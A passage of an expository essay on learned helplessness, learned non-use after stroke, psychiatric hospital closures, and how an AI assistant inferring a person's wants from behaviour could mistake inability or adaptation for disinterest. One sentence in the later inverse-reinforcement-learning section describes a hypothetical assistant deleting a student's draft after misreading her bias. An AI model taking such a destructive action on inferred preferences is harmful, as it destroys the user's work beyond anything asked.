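Limbachia, Morrow and colleagues (2021), in *Controllability over stressor decreases responses in key threat-related brain areas*, scanned pairs of people who received mild electric shocks with a loud buzzing sound. One person in each pair could end the shock by pressing a button repeatedly. The other's button had no effect, and their shocks lasted as long as their partner's. People without control showed stronger responses in regions associated with anxiety, including the anterior insula. They were told to press whenever a wheel on the screen moved, but they pressed 132 times on average, compared with 173 for people with control.

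This supports the idea that control makes the same shock less distressing. It gives less support to the circuit, because the main analysis found no clear evidence that control increased activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region earlier human research emphasised. A nearby area responded more only when the researchers relaxed their statistical threshold.

Wade‐Bohleber, Haugg and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating control over aversive stimuli is mediated by the medial prefrontal cortex*, told 25 healthy adults before each sound whether they would be able to influence its length. Medial prefrontal regions and regions that respond to rewards were more active when people expected control. Nobody actually had any control, so the experiment shows what expecting control does but not how the brain detects it. Earlier scans had conflicted, with one study linking control to more activity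 in the medial prefrontal cortex and another to less.

Neither experiment tested whether people later stopped trying, which is what matters for Ana. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso conclude from the wider literature that a sense of control is associated with more prefrontal activity and less activity in the dorsal raphe nucleus and the amygdala, a region involved in fear. They hypothesize that therapists could protect people against depression by teaching them a sense of control.

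### When trying seldom pays

People may also stop trying because trying is rarely rewarded, whether or not they think they have control. Teodorescu and Erev (2014) argued for this explanation, and Hew and Bramley later tested it in *Causal inference and learned helplessness*.

Teodorescu and Erev gave 120 students a grid of 120 keys and 100 turns. Pressing a new key took away one point and sometimes won eleven. Pressing a key they had already used didn't change their score. Depending on the group, a new key won 10%, 20% or 100% of the time. Even at 10%, a new key gained 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 points on average, so trying new keys was always better on average than repeating old ones. Half the students played this game throughout. For the other half, whether they won during the first 50 turns depended on what a matched player had done, and after that they played the normal game.

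| How often a new key won | Students with control throughout | Students who gained control halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Exploration fell from about 70% of turns to 40% | Exploration fell from about 70% of turns to 40% |
| 20% | Kept exploring on about 70% of turns | Fell to about 40% and stayed low after gaining control |
| Always | Kept exploring | Explored less at first, then recovered at once |

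Only the 20% group showed the classic pattern of helplessness. Even students with full control gave up when wins were rarer, and losing control did no lasting harm when wins were certain. To explain this, Teodorescu and Erev propose that people decide whether to try by recalling a few past attempts. If one attempt in ten succeeds and someone recalls three at random, there is a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) that all three were failures. She will then conclude that it isn't worth trying, even if the rare success would more than make up for the effort.

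The students' own ratings of how much control they had didn't differ between the groups. A less direct measure, based on predicting another player's results, showed a clear loss of perceived control only among students whose new keys always won, and those students recovered immediately. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people stop trying because they see that they have no control.

Hew and Bramley found the opposite with a different game. They asked 93 people to keep a moving slider inside a target zone by adjusting two other sliders, whose effects they had to work out. For some people, adjustments in the three training rounds had weak and erratic effects. Everyone had good control in the three test rounds, but people who had trained with little control made fewer adjustments. A larger target zone, which made points easier to win, had no detectable effect on how often people acted.

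Hew and Bramley acknowledge that the size of the zone is an imprecise way to vary rewards, and that their low-control training mixed weak effects with random noise. Their experiment therefore doesn't rule out the rare-reward account. In real life, low control and rare rewards usually occur together, because people with little control seldom succeed.

The accounts recommend different kinds of help. If Ana doubts that her actions matter, one outing that she clearly managed herself could change her mind. If she is judging from the few outings she remembers, she needs several pleasant ones, because a single wonderful morning at the market won't outweigh five that ended on a wet bench.

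Both experiments also give reason not to rely on how much control people say they have. Self-ratings didn't explain who gave up in the key game, and adding them didn't help Hew and Bramley predict how often people would act. Ana may be helpless but unable to say that she feels that way.

### Expecting less and wanting less

Learned helplessness changes what a person expects, while an adaptive preference changes what she wants. Hiroto's students who sat through the tone disliked it as much as those who had learned to stop it, and the dogs that no longer jumped had reacted normally when the shocks in the box began. Both groups still wanted relief. If Ana is helpless, she may say yes when a neighbour asks whether she would like to go to the market, and still not go. If her wants have adapted, she will say no.

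The two states should also feel different. In Elster's account, adaptation relieves frustration, so the fox walks away untroubled. Abramson and colleagues expect people to become depressed when they have learned that they can't control an outcome. Someone who stays in and is unhappy about it is more likely to be helpless than someone who stays in contentedly, although poor health or grief could also explain the unhappiness.

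The two can't always be separated so neatly. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso report that helplessness can reduce interest in pleasant things, so a helpless person might say no as well. In rats, some loss of interest seems to come from the stress itself. Shocks make rats less keen on sugar water, and Baratta and colleagues report that this happens whether or not the rats can stop the shocks. If people are similar, two hard years could have weakened Ana's wish to go out, while her lack of control separately stopped her trying.

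Helplessness may also lead people to adapt their preferences. Elster's fox turns against the grapes because he is sure he can't get them, and a helpless person is similarly sure even when the grapes are within reach. Ana might say "I'd love to, but I can't" in the first winter and "I don't care for markets" by the third. An observer who asked only in the third winter would record disinterest and miss the false expectation that led to it.

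### Getting someone to try again

In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog* (1968), Seligman, Maier and Geer tried to help four dogs that had failed to escape in two sessions a week apart. They took away the barrier, leaving only a low divider to step over, and called "Here, boy" from the safe side. One dog began to escape reliably after 20 trials, but the other three stayed silent and still. The researchers then put leashes on them and dragged them to the safe side on each trial until they started moving by themselves. One dog needed 20 pulls. Afterwards all four escaped on every trial, even with the barrier back at shoulder height, and still did five to ten days later.

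There was no untreated comparison group. But the dogs had failed almost every time until then, so all four are unlikely to have recovered by chance just as the treatment began.

Making escape easy and inviting them to try wasn't enough for three of the four dogs. The owner of Ana's building has similarly made going out easier by mending the lift, and her neighbour has invited her to the market. If Ana has learned helplessness, she may need to experience a successful outing before she believes one is possible. Nobody should force her, but if she agrees, a physiotherapist or friend could walk with her on a route so short that it is almost certain to go well.

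Under the 1978 theory, if Ana thinks the walk went well because her friend held her arm, she may learn only that she can go out with that friend. Baratta and colleagues would also want her to notice that her own actions made the walk go well, since control that rats exercised out of habit didn't protect them. Her friend could let her choose the route and press the lift button, and then walk a few steps behind on the next outing. Baratta and colleagues suggest more broadly that therapists should teach people to examine whether their actions work instead of drilling them in better habits, though they call this step from rats to people speculative.

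Earlier success can also prevent helplessness. In a second experiment, Seligman and Maier let nine dogs escape shocks in the box before giving them inescapable ones in the harness. These dogs kept pressing the useless panels more than other dogs, and later escaped about as well as dogs that had received no harness shocks. Being able to escape in the box was what helped them, because another nine dogs that received inescapable shocks there became helpless. In rats, one experience of control in adolescence still protected them 56 days later. A tenant who had made a previous landlord mend the roof might therefore have coped better with the two years than Ana did.

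It is harder to say how much of this applies to lives like Ana's. The animals suffered intense pain for minutes, while she endured a long inconvenience that cut her off from people. The human experiments exposed participants, mostly students, to mild unpleasantness for less than an hour, and no ethical experiment could take away someone's control for two years. Hew and Bramley caution that results from such a short game may not extend to helplessness that builds up over a long time.

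Seligman's proposal that learned helplessness is a model of depression has also drawn criticism. Gencturk and Unal (2024), in *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety*, describe early objections that depressed people often blame themselves for bad outcomes, although the original theory implied that they should see no connection with their own actions. The 1978 revision answered this by allowing for people who blame their own lack of ability, but it relied on beliefs and interpretations, which researchers can't assess in rats. Depressed people also differ so much from one another that helplessness may describe only some of them.

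The experiments show that people and animals can fail to use an option that is open to them and would benefit them. They can't show how often this explains a case like Ana's, because in daily life nobody has set up the option and checked that it works. Checking is easier when the option is a movement of the person's own body, as in learned non-use, where someone stops using a weakened arm and doesn't start again after it recovers.

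## Non-use where ability can be measured: stroke wards and care homes

Suppose Ana's neighbour Jorge had a stroke four years ago that weakened his right arm. He can pick up a cup with that hand when a therapist asks him to, but at home he drinks with his left hand and keeps the right one in his lap. It might take weeks to find out whether Ana can manage the street, but a therapist can test Jorge's arm in an afternoon and then ask how much he uses it at home. Stroke researchers can therefore measure what a person can do separately from what that person does, which Ana's neighbours cannot.

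### Monkeys that stopped using an arm

The best-known explanation for cases like Jorge's comes from the psychologist Edward Taub, who worked with monkeys before he worked with patients. Researchers cut the nerves that carry feeling from one of a monkey's arms to its spinal cord, but left the nerves that move the arm intact. The monkey never used the arm again on its own. Mott and Sherrington observed this in 1895, and Sherrington reasoned that the monkey could not use the arm because the operation had destroyed the reflexes needed for useful movement.

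Taub, Uswatte and Mark (2014), in *The functional significance of cortical reorganization*, describe two ways of reversing non-use in monkeys that had lost feeling in one arm. Researchers could restrain the good arm for about a week, or train the numb arm by shaping, which means rewarding small steps towards a goal. Either way, the monkeys began to use the numb arm again for many purposes, such as picking things up between thumb and forefinger. Their movements were clumsy because they couldn't feel what they were doing, but they were effective. Most of the monkeys had not used the arm for more than six months before training began. According to *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training*, shaping even taught young monkeys to grasp when they had lost feeling in the arm at birth or earlier and had never grasped anything.

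Taub proposes that damage to the nervous system makes nearby nerve cells harder to excite for a while. If the monkey tries its numb arm during this period, it fails or has to make a great effort. *Recovery after brain injury* (2013) describes both as punishments that make another attempt less likely. Meanwhile, the monkey gets food with its good arm. By the time the nerve cells recover, it has stopped trying the numb arm, so it never finds out that the arm would now work. Taub calls this learned non-use.

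Learned non-use resembles learned helplessness, and *Feasibility and effects of patient-cooperative robot-aided gait training* (2012) traces Taub's idea to that theory. But the yoked dogs learned that nothing they did affected the shocks, while the monkeys learned to use the arm that worked better, a lesson that was correct at the time but later became outdated. The monkeys also weren't passive, and neither is Jorge. He still gets his coffee and may be cheerful about it, so a visitor looking for the dejection that goes with helplessness won't notice anything wrong.

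### What the arm can do and what it does

In the Wolf Motor Function Test, Jorge performs set tasks with his weak arm in a laboratory, and a therapist rates how well he does them. In the Motor Activity Log, an interviewer asks him how much and how well he has used the arm in 30 everyday activities. In the World Health Organization's terms, the Wolf test measures capacity and the log measures performance.

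Taub's early patients showed how large the gap between ability and use can be. All had passed a minimum test of movement before joining his trials. Yet before treatment, those in the larger trial reported using the weak arm only about a tenth as much as before the stroke. Taub and colleagues give 9% in their text and 14% beside a graph.

Some of the gap may reflect a sensible choice. Han, Arbib and Schweighofer note in *Stroke Rehabilitation Reaches a Threshold* (2008) that using a weakened hand successfully takes more effort and attention, so a man with one good hand has a reason to prefer it even if he knows exactly what the other can do. Learned non-use would explain only why Jorge avoids the arm more than the effort justifies, and neither test measures how much effort he thinks a cup of coffee is worth.

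The two scores also rest on different evidence. A therapist watches Jorge during the Wolf test, but the log depends on his memory. If he forgets the times he steadied a jar with his right hand, the gap will look wider than it is.

### Getting the arm back into use

Taub turned the methods that had worked on monkeys into a treatment called constraint-induced movement therapy. According to *Advances in Stroke Neurorehabilitation* (2023), patients usually wear a mitt or splint on the good hand for 90% of the day and train the weak arm for up to six hours a day over two weeks.

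Doctors used to think that patients stopped improving about a year after a stroke. Taub's first two trials therefore recruited people whose strokes had happened between one and twenty years earlier, four years on average, and randomly assigned them to the therapy or a placebo treatment. In the larger trial, the 21 people who received the therapy went from using the arm about 10% as much as before the stroke to 52% as much. The 20 people in the placebo group hardly changed. Two years later, use in the treated group had fallen by 23% from its peak, which would leave it at about 40% of its level before the stroke.

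Patients can benefit from treatment even decades after a stroke. Taub and colleagues treated a 55-year-old man who had had his stroke at age five, and he improved as much as their average patient. His 50 years of non-use were very weak evidence of what he could learn to do.

The speed of improvement is another reason to think that patients already had some of the ability. Han and colleagues report that half of the eventual improvement in the Motor Activity Log appears by the end of the first day of treatment, and an arm is unlikely to recover that much control in a day. But a patient who has worn a mitt all day has had to use the weak arm, so a high score that evening is little evidence that he will keep using it when the mitt comes off.

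The mitt matters least. An early study that only restrained the good arm found a small effect, and Taub's group later found that therapists didn't need restraint if they arranged the training well. The group's "transfer package", which helps patients use at home what they have practised in the laboratory, matters much more. Patients sign a contract about when they will use the weak arm, keep a diary, and work through obstacles with the therapist, who phones them every week for the first month. If Jorge avoids using his right hand because he might spill coffee on the carpet, they might agree that he will fill the cup halfway and drink in the kitchen.

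The Motor Activity Log is a problematic measure of the result because it is also part of the treatment. Therapists go through it with patients every day as part of the transfer package, and a patient who has signed a contract to use his arm may be inclined to say that he did. Other laboratories mostly report smaller gains than Taub's. He attributes this to their leaving out parts of the therapy, especially the transfer package, and his own group got smaller gains when it left them out. Both findings would also fit a package that improves patients' answers more than their use of the arm.

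Brain scans count against that suspicion. In a study by Gauthier and colleagues, patients who received the transfer package gained grey matter in areas that control movement and sensation, and those who reported the largest increases in use tended to gain the most. Patients who didn't receive it didn't show these gains. Exaggerated answers alone wouldn't produce this pattern, although the scans can't show whether the growth caused the extra use or resulted from it.

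The main independent evidence comes from EXCITE, a randomised trial at several American centres that Steven Wolf and colleagues published in 2006. Its participants had had a stroke three to nine months earlier. According to *Correlation of Motor-Task Related Brain Activation Changes With Motor Performance Changes*, a report on one of its substudies, the therapy significantly improved both what people could do with the arm and how much they used it. Earlier treatment had a larger effect at first, but people who had waited did equally well in the long run. The trial therefore detected no lasting harm from some extra months of non-use in these patients.

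Later evidence mostly supports this. *Timing and Dose of Constraint-Induced Movement Therapy after Stroke*, a 2023 meta-analysis, found that the therapy improved ability on the Wolf test more than traditional rehabilitation did. Gains on the Motor Activity Log were especially clear among people whose strokes were long past, in whom one would expect non-use to have become a habit. The analysis covered patients with some remaining use of the arm and unimpaired thinking. Taub and colleagues estimate that the therapy suits at least half of long-term stroke patients with movement problems. They have also treated people with paralysed, clenched hands, adding electrical stimulation and other methods. Afterwards, those patients could use the hand to hold a sheet of paper still while writing with the other.

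### A threshold for recovery

Patients who keep using the arm after therapy get practice in daily life, but if they don't use it, the gains may fade. Han and colleagues built a computer simulation to work out when each would happen. A simulated person chooses which arm to use to reach for each target, and the targets appear in random directions around a circle. As in Jorge's case, the stroke affects the right arm.

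One part of the simulation controls movement, using 500 neurons for each arm. Each neuron fires most strongly for reaches in its own preferred direction, and the sum of their activity determines the direction in which the hand moves. After every reach, the neurons' preferred directions shift in a way that reduces the error. They also shift towards the intended direction of the reach, so common movements draw neurons away from rare ones.

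The other part chooses the arm. For each direction, it keeps a running estimate, called a value, of how well each arm does there. Accurate reaches raise the value and bad ones lower it, and there is a small bonus for using the arm on the same side as the target. The simulation turns the two values into a probability:

chance of using the weak arm = 1 / (1 + e^(10 × (value of good arm − value of weak arm)))

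Some invented values show how steep this is.

| Value of good arm | Value of weak arm | Chance of using the weak arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | Under 1% |

An arm that is somewhat worse therefore gets very little use, so the patient has few chances to practise with it or discover that it has improved.

To simulate a stroke, Han and colleagues deleted the right arm's neurons for a quarter of reach directions, then let the simulation choose either arm for 500 reaches. The weak arm's aim improved because each error retuned the surviving neurons. But its early failures lowered its value, so the simulation used it less and less. Anyone who judged the arm by how often it moved would have thought it was getting worse.

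The simulation then forced use of the weak arm for a set number of reaches, as in therapy, and then allowed a free choice of arm for 3,000 more.

| Forced reaches with the weak arm | Use of the weak arm afterwards |
|---|---|
| 200 | Soon fell back almost to zero |
| 400 | Held steady |
| 800 or more | Started high and kept rising |

After more than 420 forced reaches, using the weak arm improved its aim, which raised the arm's value and led to more use. With fewer, the good arm took over and the weak arm's remaining neurons shifted towards other movements, which worsened its aim and lowered its value further.

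The figure of 420 depends on the simulation's settings and can't be used to estimate how much therapy Jorge needs. Larger strokes raise the threshold, and Han and colleagues predict that for most severe strokes no amount of training would reach it. The threshold also disappears if any one of the simulation's three kinds of learning is switched off, so it is credible only if all three are. The simulated brain is also crude, because its aim depends heavily on the size of the damage, whereas people with mild or moderate strokes aim almost normally.

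*Use It and Improve It or Lose It* (Hidaka, Han and colleagues, 2012) tested the idea on records of people who had received the therapy in the EXCITE trial. Of the several mathematical models of recovery it compared, the one in which ability and use affect each other fitted best. This supports a feedback loop, though such a loop need not have a threshold. There is less support for the downward half of the loop, in which people lose control of an arm they don't use. According to *Computational neurorehabilitation* (2016), this loss is logical to expect, but no research had yet documented it.

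Han and colleagues suggest a way for therapists to find out whether a patient is above the threshold. The therapist would train him for a short time, measure how often he uses the arm unprompted, pause training for several weeks, and measure again. If use has risen, therapy can stop. If it has fallen or is still low, he needs another round.

Ana's friend could copy this by going out with her regularly for a month, stopping, and then counting how often Ana goes out by herself in the following week and again six weeks later. Counting only in the first week could mislead her, because in the simulation even 200 forced reaches raised use briefly. The simulated person always wants to reach the target, but Ana may not always want to go out. If her outings dwindle, she may need more practice, or she may have found that she doesn't much like going out. Her friend would have to ask her before arranging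 another month.

### When help replaces the attempt

A helper, like the good arm, can keep a stroke patient from using the weak one. If Jorge's wife cuts up his food, he eats well but his right hand gets no practice. She was right to do it in the first weeks, when he couldn't, but as long as she continues, neither of them will find out whether he can now do it himself.

The same thing happens with speech. After a stroke, some people find talking so slow and embarrassing that they almost give it up, and instead gesture, stay silent, or let a carer speak for them. Taub and colleagues regard this as another kind of learned non-use. Therapists worked with patients who had already had extensive conventional therapy and seemed unlikely to recover any more speech. The patients practised talking for three hours every weekday for two weeks, in steadily harder steps, and their speech improved. Before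 the treatment, a dinner guest might have thought that such a patient had nothing to say, particularly if a spouse answered every question first.

Rehabilitation robots can also do too much of the patient's work. If a machine moves a patient's legs through a complete step whether or not he pushes, the chance of a completed step is 1 either way. By Seligman and Maier's measure, his control over the step is 1 − 1 = 0, even though every step succeeds. He has little reason to push, and his therapist can't tell from a record of perfect steps how much of the work was his. *Feasibility and effects of patient-cooperative robot-aided gait training* describes a four-week pilot of robot training intended to work with the patient. It warns that people who get too little encouragement to use their weak limbs may develop learned non-use, and that the nervous system then has no stimulus to reorganise in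 the limbs' favour.

Every morning, care-home staff choose between dressing residents and letting them dress themselves. Suppose a resident needs twenty minutes to dress herself and an assistant can dress her in three. The assistant has other people to see to, so she dresses her. A year later, the resident's notes list her as needing help with dressing. She does get that help every morning, but nobody has checked during the year whether she can dress herself without it.

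### Wanting to stay in hospital, then wanting to stay out

Long-stay psychiatric hospitals took over much more of their patients' daily lives than dressing. Friern Hospital in north London opened in 1851, and in the 1980s it still housed hundreds of patients who had lived there for more than a year. In *The most important things I have learnt in my career*, Leff (2017) recalls that the main gate was always open but very few patients went out into the street. Leff, a psychiatrist who had moved there from a teaching hospital, began to see how easily a person could get used to the place and forget the world outside. Most of the patients had nowhere to go outside the hospital, so the fact that they rarely used the gate didn't show that they wanted to stay.

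When the health authority decided to close Friern and another hospital, Claybury, Leff set up the Team for the Assessment of Psychiatric Services (TAPS) to study what happened to the patients. The team first asked the patients what they wanted. A third wanted to leave, a third wanted to stay, and a third weren't sure. The nurses thought only a third could manage outside. Consultants at Claybury went on strike for six months against the closure.

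The hospitals closed anyway. Leff, Trieman and colleagues (2000) report in *The TAPS Project* that nearly 80% of the patients moved to staffed houses with an average of eight residents. The hospital wards had 26 rules on average, and the new homes had 10. *Team for the Assessment of Psychiatric Services (TAPS) Project 33* (1996) found that, after a year, over 80% of the discharged patients wanted to stay in their new homes. After five years, the figure was 84%.

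These numbers imply that many people changed their minds. Even if everyone who had wanted to leave or been unsure was now happy to stay in the new home, they would account for only 67% of the patients. The other 17% who were happy to stay must have come from the third who had wanted to remain in hospital, so at least half of that third had changed their minds. This assumes that the same people answered both times, which is only roughly true. Some patients died, and the researchers questioned everyone in hospital at the start but later only those who had moved out.

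A less flattering interpretation is that people may simply have preferred whatever they had got used to, like Elster's villagers, since many said both times that they wanted to stay where they were. Leff, Thornicroft and colleagues (1994), in *The TAPS Project. 22*, found that 114 patients increasingly appreciated their freedom over five years, but getting used to a place could also produce that.

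Thornicroft, Bebbington and Leff (2005), in *Outcomes for Long-Term Patients One Year After Discharge From a Psychiatric Hospital*, put more searching questions to people who had left a third London hospital after an average of about 30 years. Before the move, a third had wanted to stay. A year after it, at least 85% preferred their new home to the hospital, but only about two-thirds wanted to live there permanently. So roughly a fifth were glad to be out of hospital but didn't want to settle where they were. Elster would take that as a good sign, since people who merely adapt to their surroundings don't usually want to move on. However, only 40 people answered these questions, and some may have been too unsure of the future to say they wanted to live anywhere permanently.

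The move changed what people wanted more than it changed their illness. Thornicroft and colleagues compared the 60 people they could follow up with 131 similar patients who had remained in hospital, and found no overall difference in symptoms after a year. Symptoms therefore did not have to improve before people stopped wanting to stay in hospital.

Some abilities did improve, though slowly. Leff and colleagues report that the former patients learned to use public transport and became better at housework, though they later lost some of their domestic skills. The clearest case is a group of 72 people whom staff had judged too disturbed for ordinary homes. They went to units with up to 1.7 staff per patient. After one year, their behaviour had hardly changed, and a study that ended then would have recorded an inability. Over the next four years, their everyday skills improved significantly,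 their problem behaviour fell by more than half, and 40% of the group moved to ordinary staffed homes.

Most of the former patients still had few social contacts, which an observer might put down to schizophrenia or a liking for solitude. The TAPS team ran an experiment with two staffed homes in south London. In one street, they taught the neighbours about mental illness, and some then visited the residents and invited them round, so the residents came to know more people. In the other street, nobody visited and the residents' social circles stayed the same size. With one home in each street, the result could be due to chance or to friendlier neighbours, but it suggests that some residents had few contacts more because they weren't invited than because they weren't interested.

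Leaving an institution doesn't always open up new options. *A Systematic Review of Outcomes for People With Intellectual Disabilities* summarises a study that followed 20 men for six years after they left an old asylum. Their material conditions improved, but they still lived institutionalised lives, and the quality of their support depended on who managed the home. If one of them had said he was content to sit indoors, the move would have done little to show whether that was a real preference. *The Effectiveness of Mental Health Rehabilitation Services*, a 2021 review of 18 studies of hospital closures in seven countries, found that patients were more satisfied living in the community than in hospital. However, it rates the studies' quality as generally low, and only one of them assigned patients at random.

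The closures also moved people who had said they wanted to stay. Most were glad afterwards, but nobody could have known beforehand which ones would be, and about one in six of those asked after five years did not want to stay in their new home. A trial stay of several months, with the hospital bed kept free, would have let patients compare the two places before they decided.

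## What long non-use can tell an assistant

Suppose Ana's grandson sets up an AI assistant that plans her days and learns what she wants from what she does. The owner mended the lift sixty days ago, and Ana knows it works, but she hasn't gone out alone since. The assistant has to decide whether to keep suggesting that she do. If it grows more certain each day that she isn't interested, that is mostly because it hasn't considered other explanations.

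### Sixty days indoors

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a belief on new evidence. You start with a list of possible explanations and a chance for each. You multiply each chance by how probable the evidence would be if that explanation were true, then rescale the results so they add up to 100%.

Counting people makes the rule easier to follow. Suppose there are 1,000 people in Ana's position (all numbers here are invented). Before the assistant has watched any of them, 500 are able, willing and confident, 200 are disinterested, 150 are unable, 100 have an adaptive preference and 50 are helpless. Each person who is able, willing and confident goes out alone one day in ten, and the others never do.

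An able, willing and confident person has a 0.9 chance of staying in on any one day, and a 0.9^60 chance, or about 0.0018, of staying in for 60 days in a row. Of the 500 such people, we would expect about 0.9 to stay in the whole time. All 500 people in the other groups stayed in. Ana is therefore one of about 501 people, 200 of whom are disinterested, so the chance that she is disinterested is about 40%.

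If the designer had assumed that people can do whatever they like, and left inability, adaptive preference and helplessness off the list, only 200.9 people would remain, 200 of them uninterested. The assistant would then be 99.6% sure that Ana doesn't care to go out.

| Days without going out | Able, willing and confident | Disinterest | Inability | Adaptive preference | Helplessness | Disinterest, if the list omits the last three |
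|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 29% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 22% | 15% | 7% | 53% |
| 30 | 4% | 38% | 29% | 19% | 10% | 90% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 99.6% |

Time indoors quickly rules out "able, willing and confident". The four remaining explanations all predict the same behaviour, so they stay in the ratio 4 to 3 to 2 to 1 in every row. Another 600 days would leave disinterest at 40%, a figure that comes entirely from the starting numbers.

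The example assumes that disinterested people never go out alone, which is too strict, since most of them would go to a friend's funeral. If each had a one in a hundred chance of going out alone on any given day, only about 109 of the 200 would go 60 days without doing so, fewer than the 150 who are unable to. A very long period without a single outing alone would then be evidence against disinterest.

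Current systems are prone to the opposite error. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes software that infers people's motivations from what they do, and reports that the software tends to read too much into their behaviour. One participant called its insights "dramatized". The paper suggests letting such software decline to interpret, but says nobody has a reliable technique for this yet.

### Asking Ana

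An assistant that thinks there is a 40% chance that Ana is uninterested in going out alone has good reason to ask her whether she would like to. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 95% of uninterested people would say no, along with 90% of those with an adaptive preference, 30% of those with learned helplessness and 10% of those who are unable to go out alone.

| Explanation | People who stayed in | Of these, say no | Share of everyone who says no |
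|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterest | 200 | 190 | 61% |
| Adaptive preference | 100 | 90 | 29% |
| Helplessness | 50 | 15 | 5% |
| Inability | 150 | 15 | 5% |

If Ana says no, the chance of inability falls from 30% to 5%. But disinterest remains about twice as likely as adaptive preference, because people in both groups nearly always say no.

The assistant would learn more from a yes. Of the 190 people who say yes, 135 are unable, 35 are helpless, and only 10 are disinterested. The assistant could then look for what keeps Ana at home instead of wondering whether she wants to go out.

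Some evidence suggests that asking people can reveal wants that don't show in their behaviour. *Perceived Opportunities for Physical Activity and Willingness to Be More Active* found that some of the least active older adults wanted to do more, whether or not they thought they had good opportunities. But respondents decided for themselves what counted as an opportunity, so someone who said she had no good ones might have been thinking of her own strength or of the streets around her.

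A follow-up question would help. The interviewers for *Individual and environmental factors underlying life space of older people* ask whether a person avoids going outdoors by day or in the evening, and then why, partly to find people who are afraid to go out. If Ana said she was afraid of falling, the assistant should give more weight to helplessness, though her fear might also be justified.

### Wants that fade while the assistant waits

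The answers above came from people whose wants had stopped changing. Suppose instead that the 150 unable people have a lasting restriction, such as a bad hip. At first they all want to go out, but each month 5% of those who still want to go out stop wanting to. After 24 months, 0.95^24, or 29%, still want to go out, and the other 71% have adapted.

| Months of restriction | Share of the 150 who have adapted | Share of the 150 who would say yes | Chance of disinterest after a no | Chance of adaptive preference after a no |
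|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90% | 61% | 29% |
| 12 | 46% | 53% | 52% | 42% |
| 24 | 71% | 33% | 48% | 47% |

After two years, a no is barely better evidence of disinterest than of adaptation, but an assistant that kept using the original figures would still put the chance of disinterest at 61%. By then 79 in every 100 people would say no, up from 62 at the start, and all the extra refusals would come from people who had wanted to go out when the restriction began.

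Nobody has measured how fast people adapt in this way. If half a percent of people adapted each month, only 11% would have adapted after two years, and asking would remain useful for much longer. Since the assistant can't know the rate, it should ask early and keep the answer. What Ana said in the first month may be the only record of something she wanted then but no longer wants.

### Why more watching doesn't help

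The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that tries to infer what people want from what they do. Its researchers describe a person's wants with a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a number for how much she values it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use the term "planner" for whatever turns those wants into behaviour, including all her skill, mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour that the wants and the planner produce together.

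Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour is compatible with any set of wants. Whatever wants we assign to Ana, we can pair them with a planner that ignores them and always makes her do what she in fact does, and the pair will predict her behaviour perfectly.

Some of these pairs are absurd. In one, Ana wants exactly what she does and is perfect at getting it. In another, she wants the opposite of everything she does and always picks the worst action for her purposes. In a third, she wants nothing and acts as she does anyway. The proof already assumes that the observer knows exactly how she would act in every situation, so watching her for longer, or in other buildings, wouldn't help.

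Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. The absurd pairs are very simple by this measure. Given a record of what Ana does, a very short program can produce "she wants whatever she does". Reversing both her wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so we can't use simplicity to tell a want from its opposite.

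A realistic explanation of someone's wants and biases has to be longer, because it must include how strongly each bias affects the person. For example, in one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue that realistic explanations must be longer but don't prove it, since nobody has a formal definition of a realistic explanation.

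Whatever an assistant does, some possible set of wants would make its choices at least half as bad as the worst mistake it could have made. Yet people judge one another's wants every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and how sensibly they behave, which they could not have learned from observation alone. One is that a person who fails to reach a goal she could have reached may not have wanted to fail.

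People seem to make such assumptions readily. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), participants explained a character's choice of where to eat. Their common explanations included his tastes, but also that he hadn't known one shop was open or had wrongly believed another was.

In the example of the 1,000 people, the starting numbers and the rates at which each group says no are normative assumptions and don't come from Ana's 60 days indoors. A designer who doesn't want to make such assumptions could instead give the assistant an empowerment objective, which rewards it for expanding what Ana can do.

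### Assumptions that could break the tie

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) tries two ways around the impossibility result. One is to assume that people are nearly as good as possible at getting what they want. This is risky for Ana, because an assistant that also believes she can go out whenever she likes has to conclude that she prefers not to.

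One example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An assistant that misunderstood the student's mistake might infer that the student likes writing late into the night, and delete the draft so the student could enjoy writing it again.

The other way is to learn how the person goes about tasks where the observer already knows what she wants, then apply this to tasks where her wants are unknown. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also recommends this as a practical solution. Suppose Ana has run out of her heart tablets, which she certainly wants, and nobody can deliver them. If she still doesn't go to the chemist, something other than disinterest is keeping her at home.

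The results have been mixed. In tests with simulated people, Shah and colleagues inferred wants more accurately by learning how a person plans than by assuming the wrong kind of bias. But they had to use a neural network to imitate the person's planning, and its errors reduced accuracy by more than the learning improved it. The approach also relies on what they call a strong assumption, that people plan the same way across similar tasks. Ana might bring herself to go out for her tablets but not for tomatoes. And if she did fetch the tablets, the assistant would learn that she can go out, but not whether she had lost interest in the market while she couldn't.

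The assumptions needn't be as strong as perfect rationality, according to *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023), which fixes some features of how a person decides and infers the rest from behaviour. But the observer still has to choose which features to fix. Inferring people's restrictions raises the same problem. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that many combinations of wants and restrictions can explain the same behaviour. These methods therefore generally assume that the wants are known and look for the smallest set of restrictions that fits, but the assistant knows neither Ana's wants nor Ana's restrictions.

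### Mistakes about which options she had

An assistant can also go wrong by misjudging what a person could have done. Many systems assume that people usually choose the better option but sometimes slip, using a formula like the one that chose between the two arms in the stroke simulation:

chance of choosing an option = e^(value of that option) / sum of e^(value) over all the options

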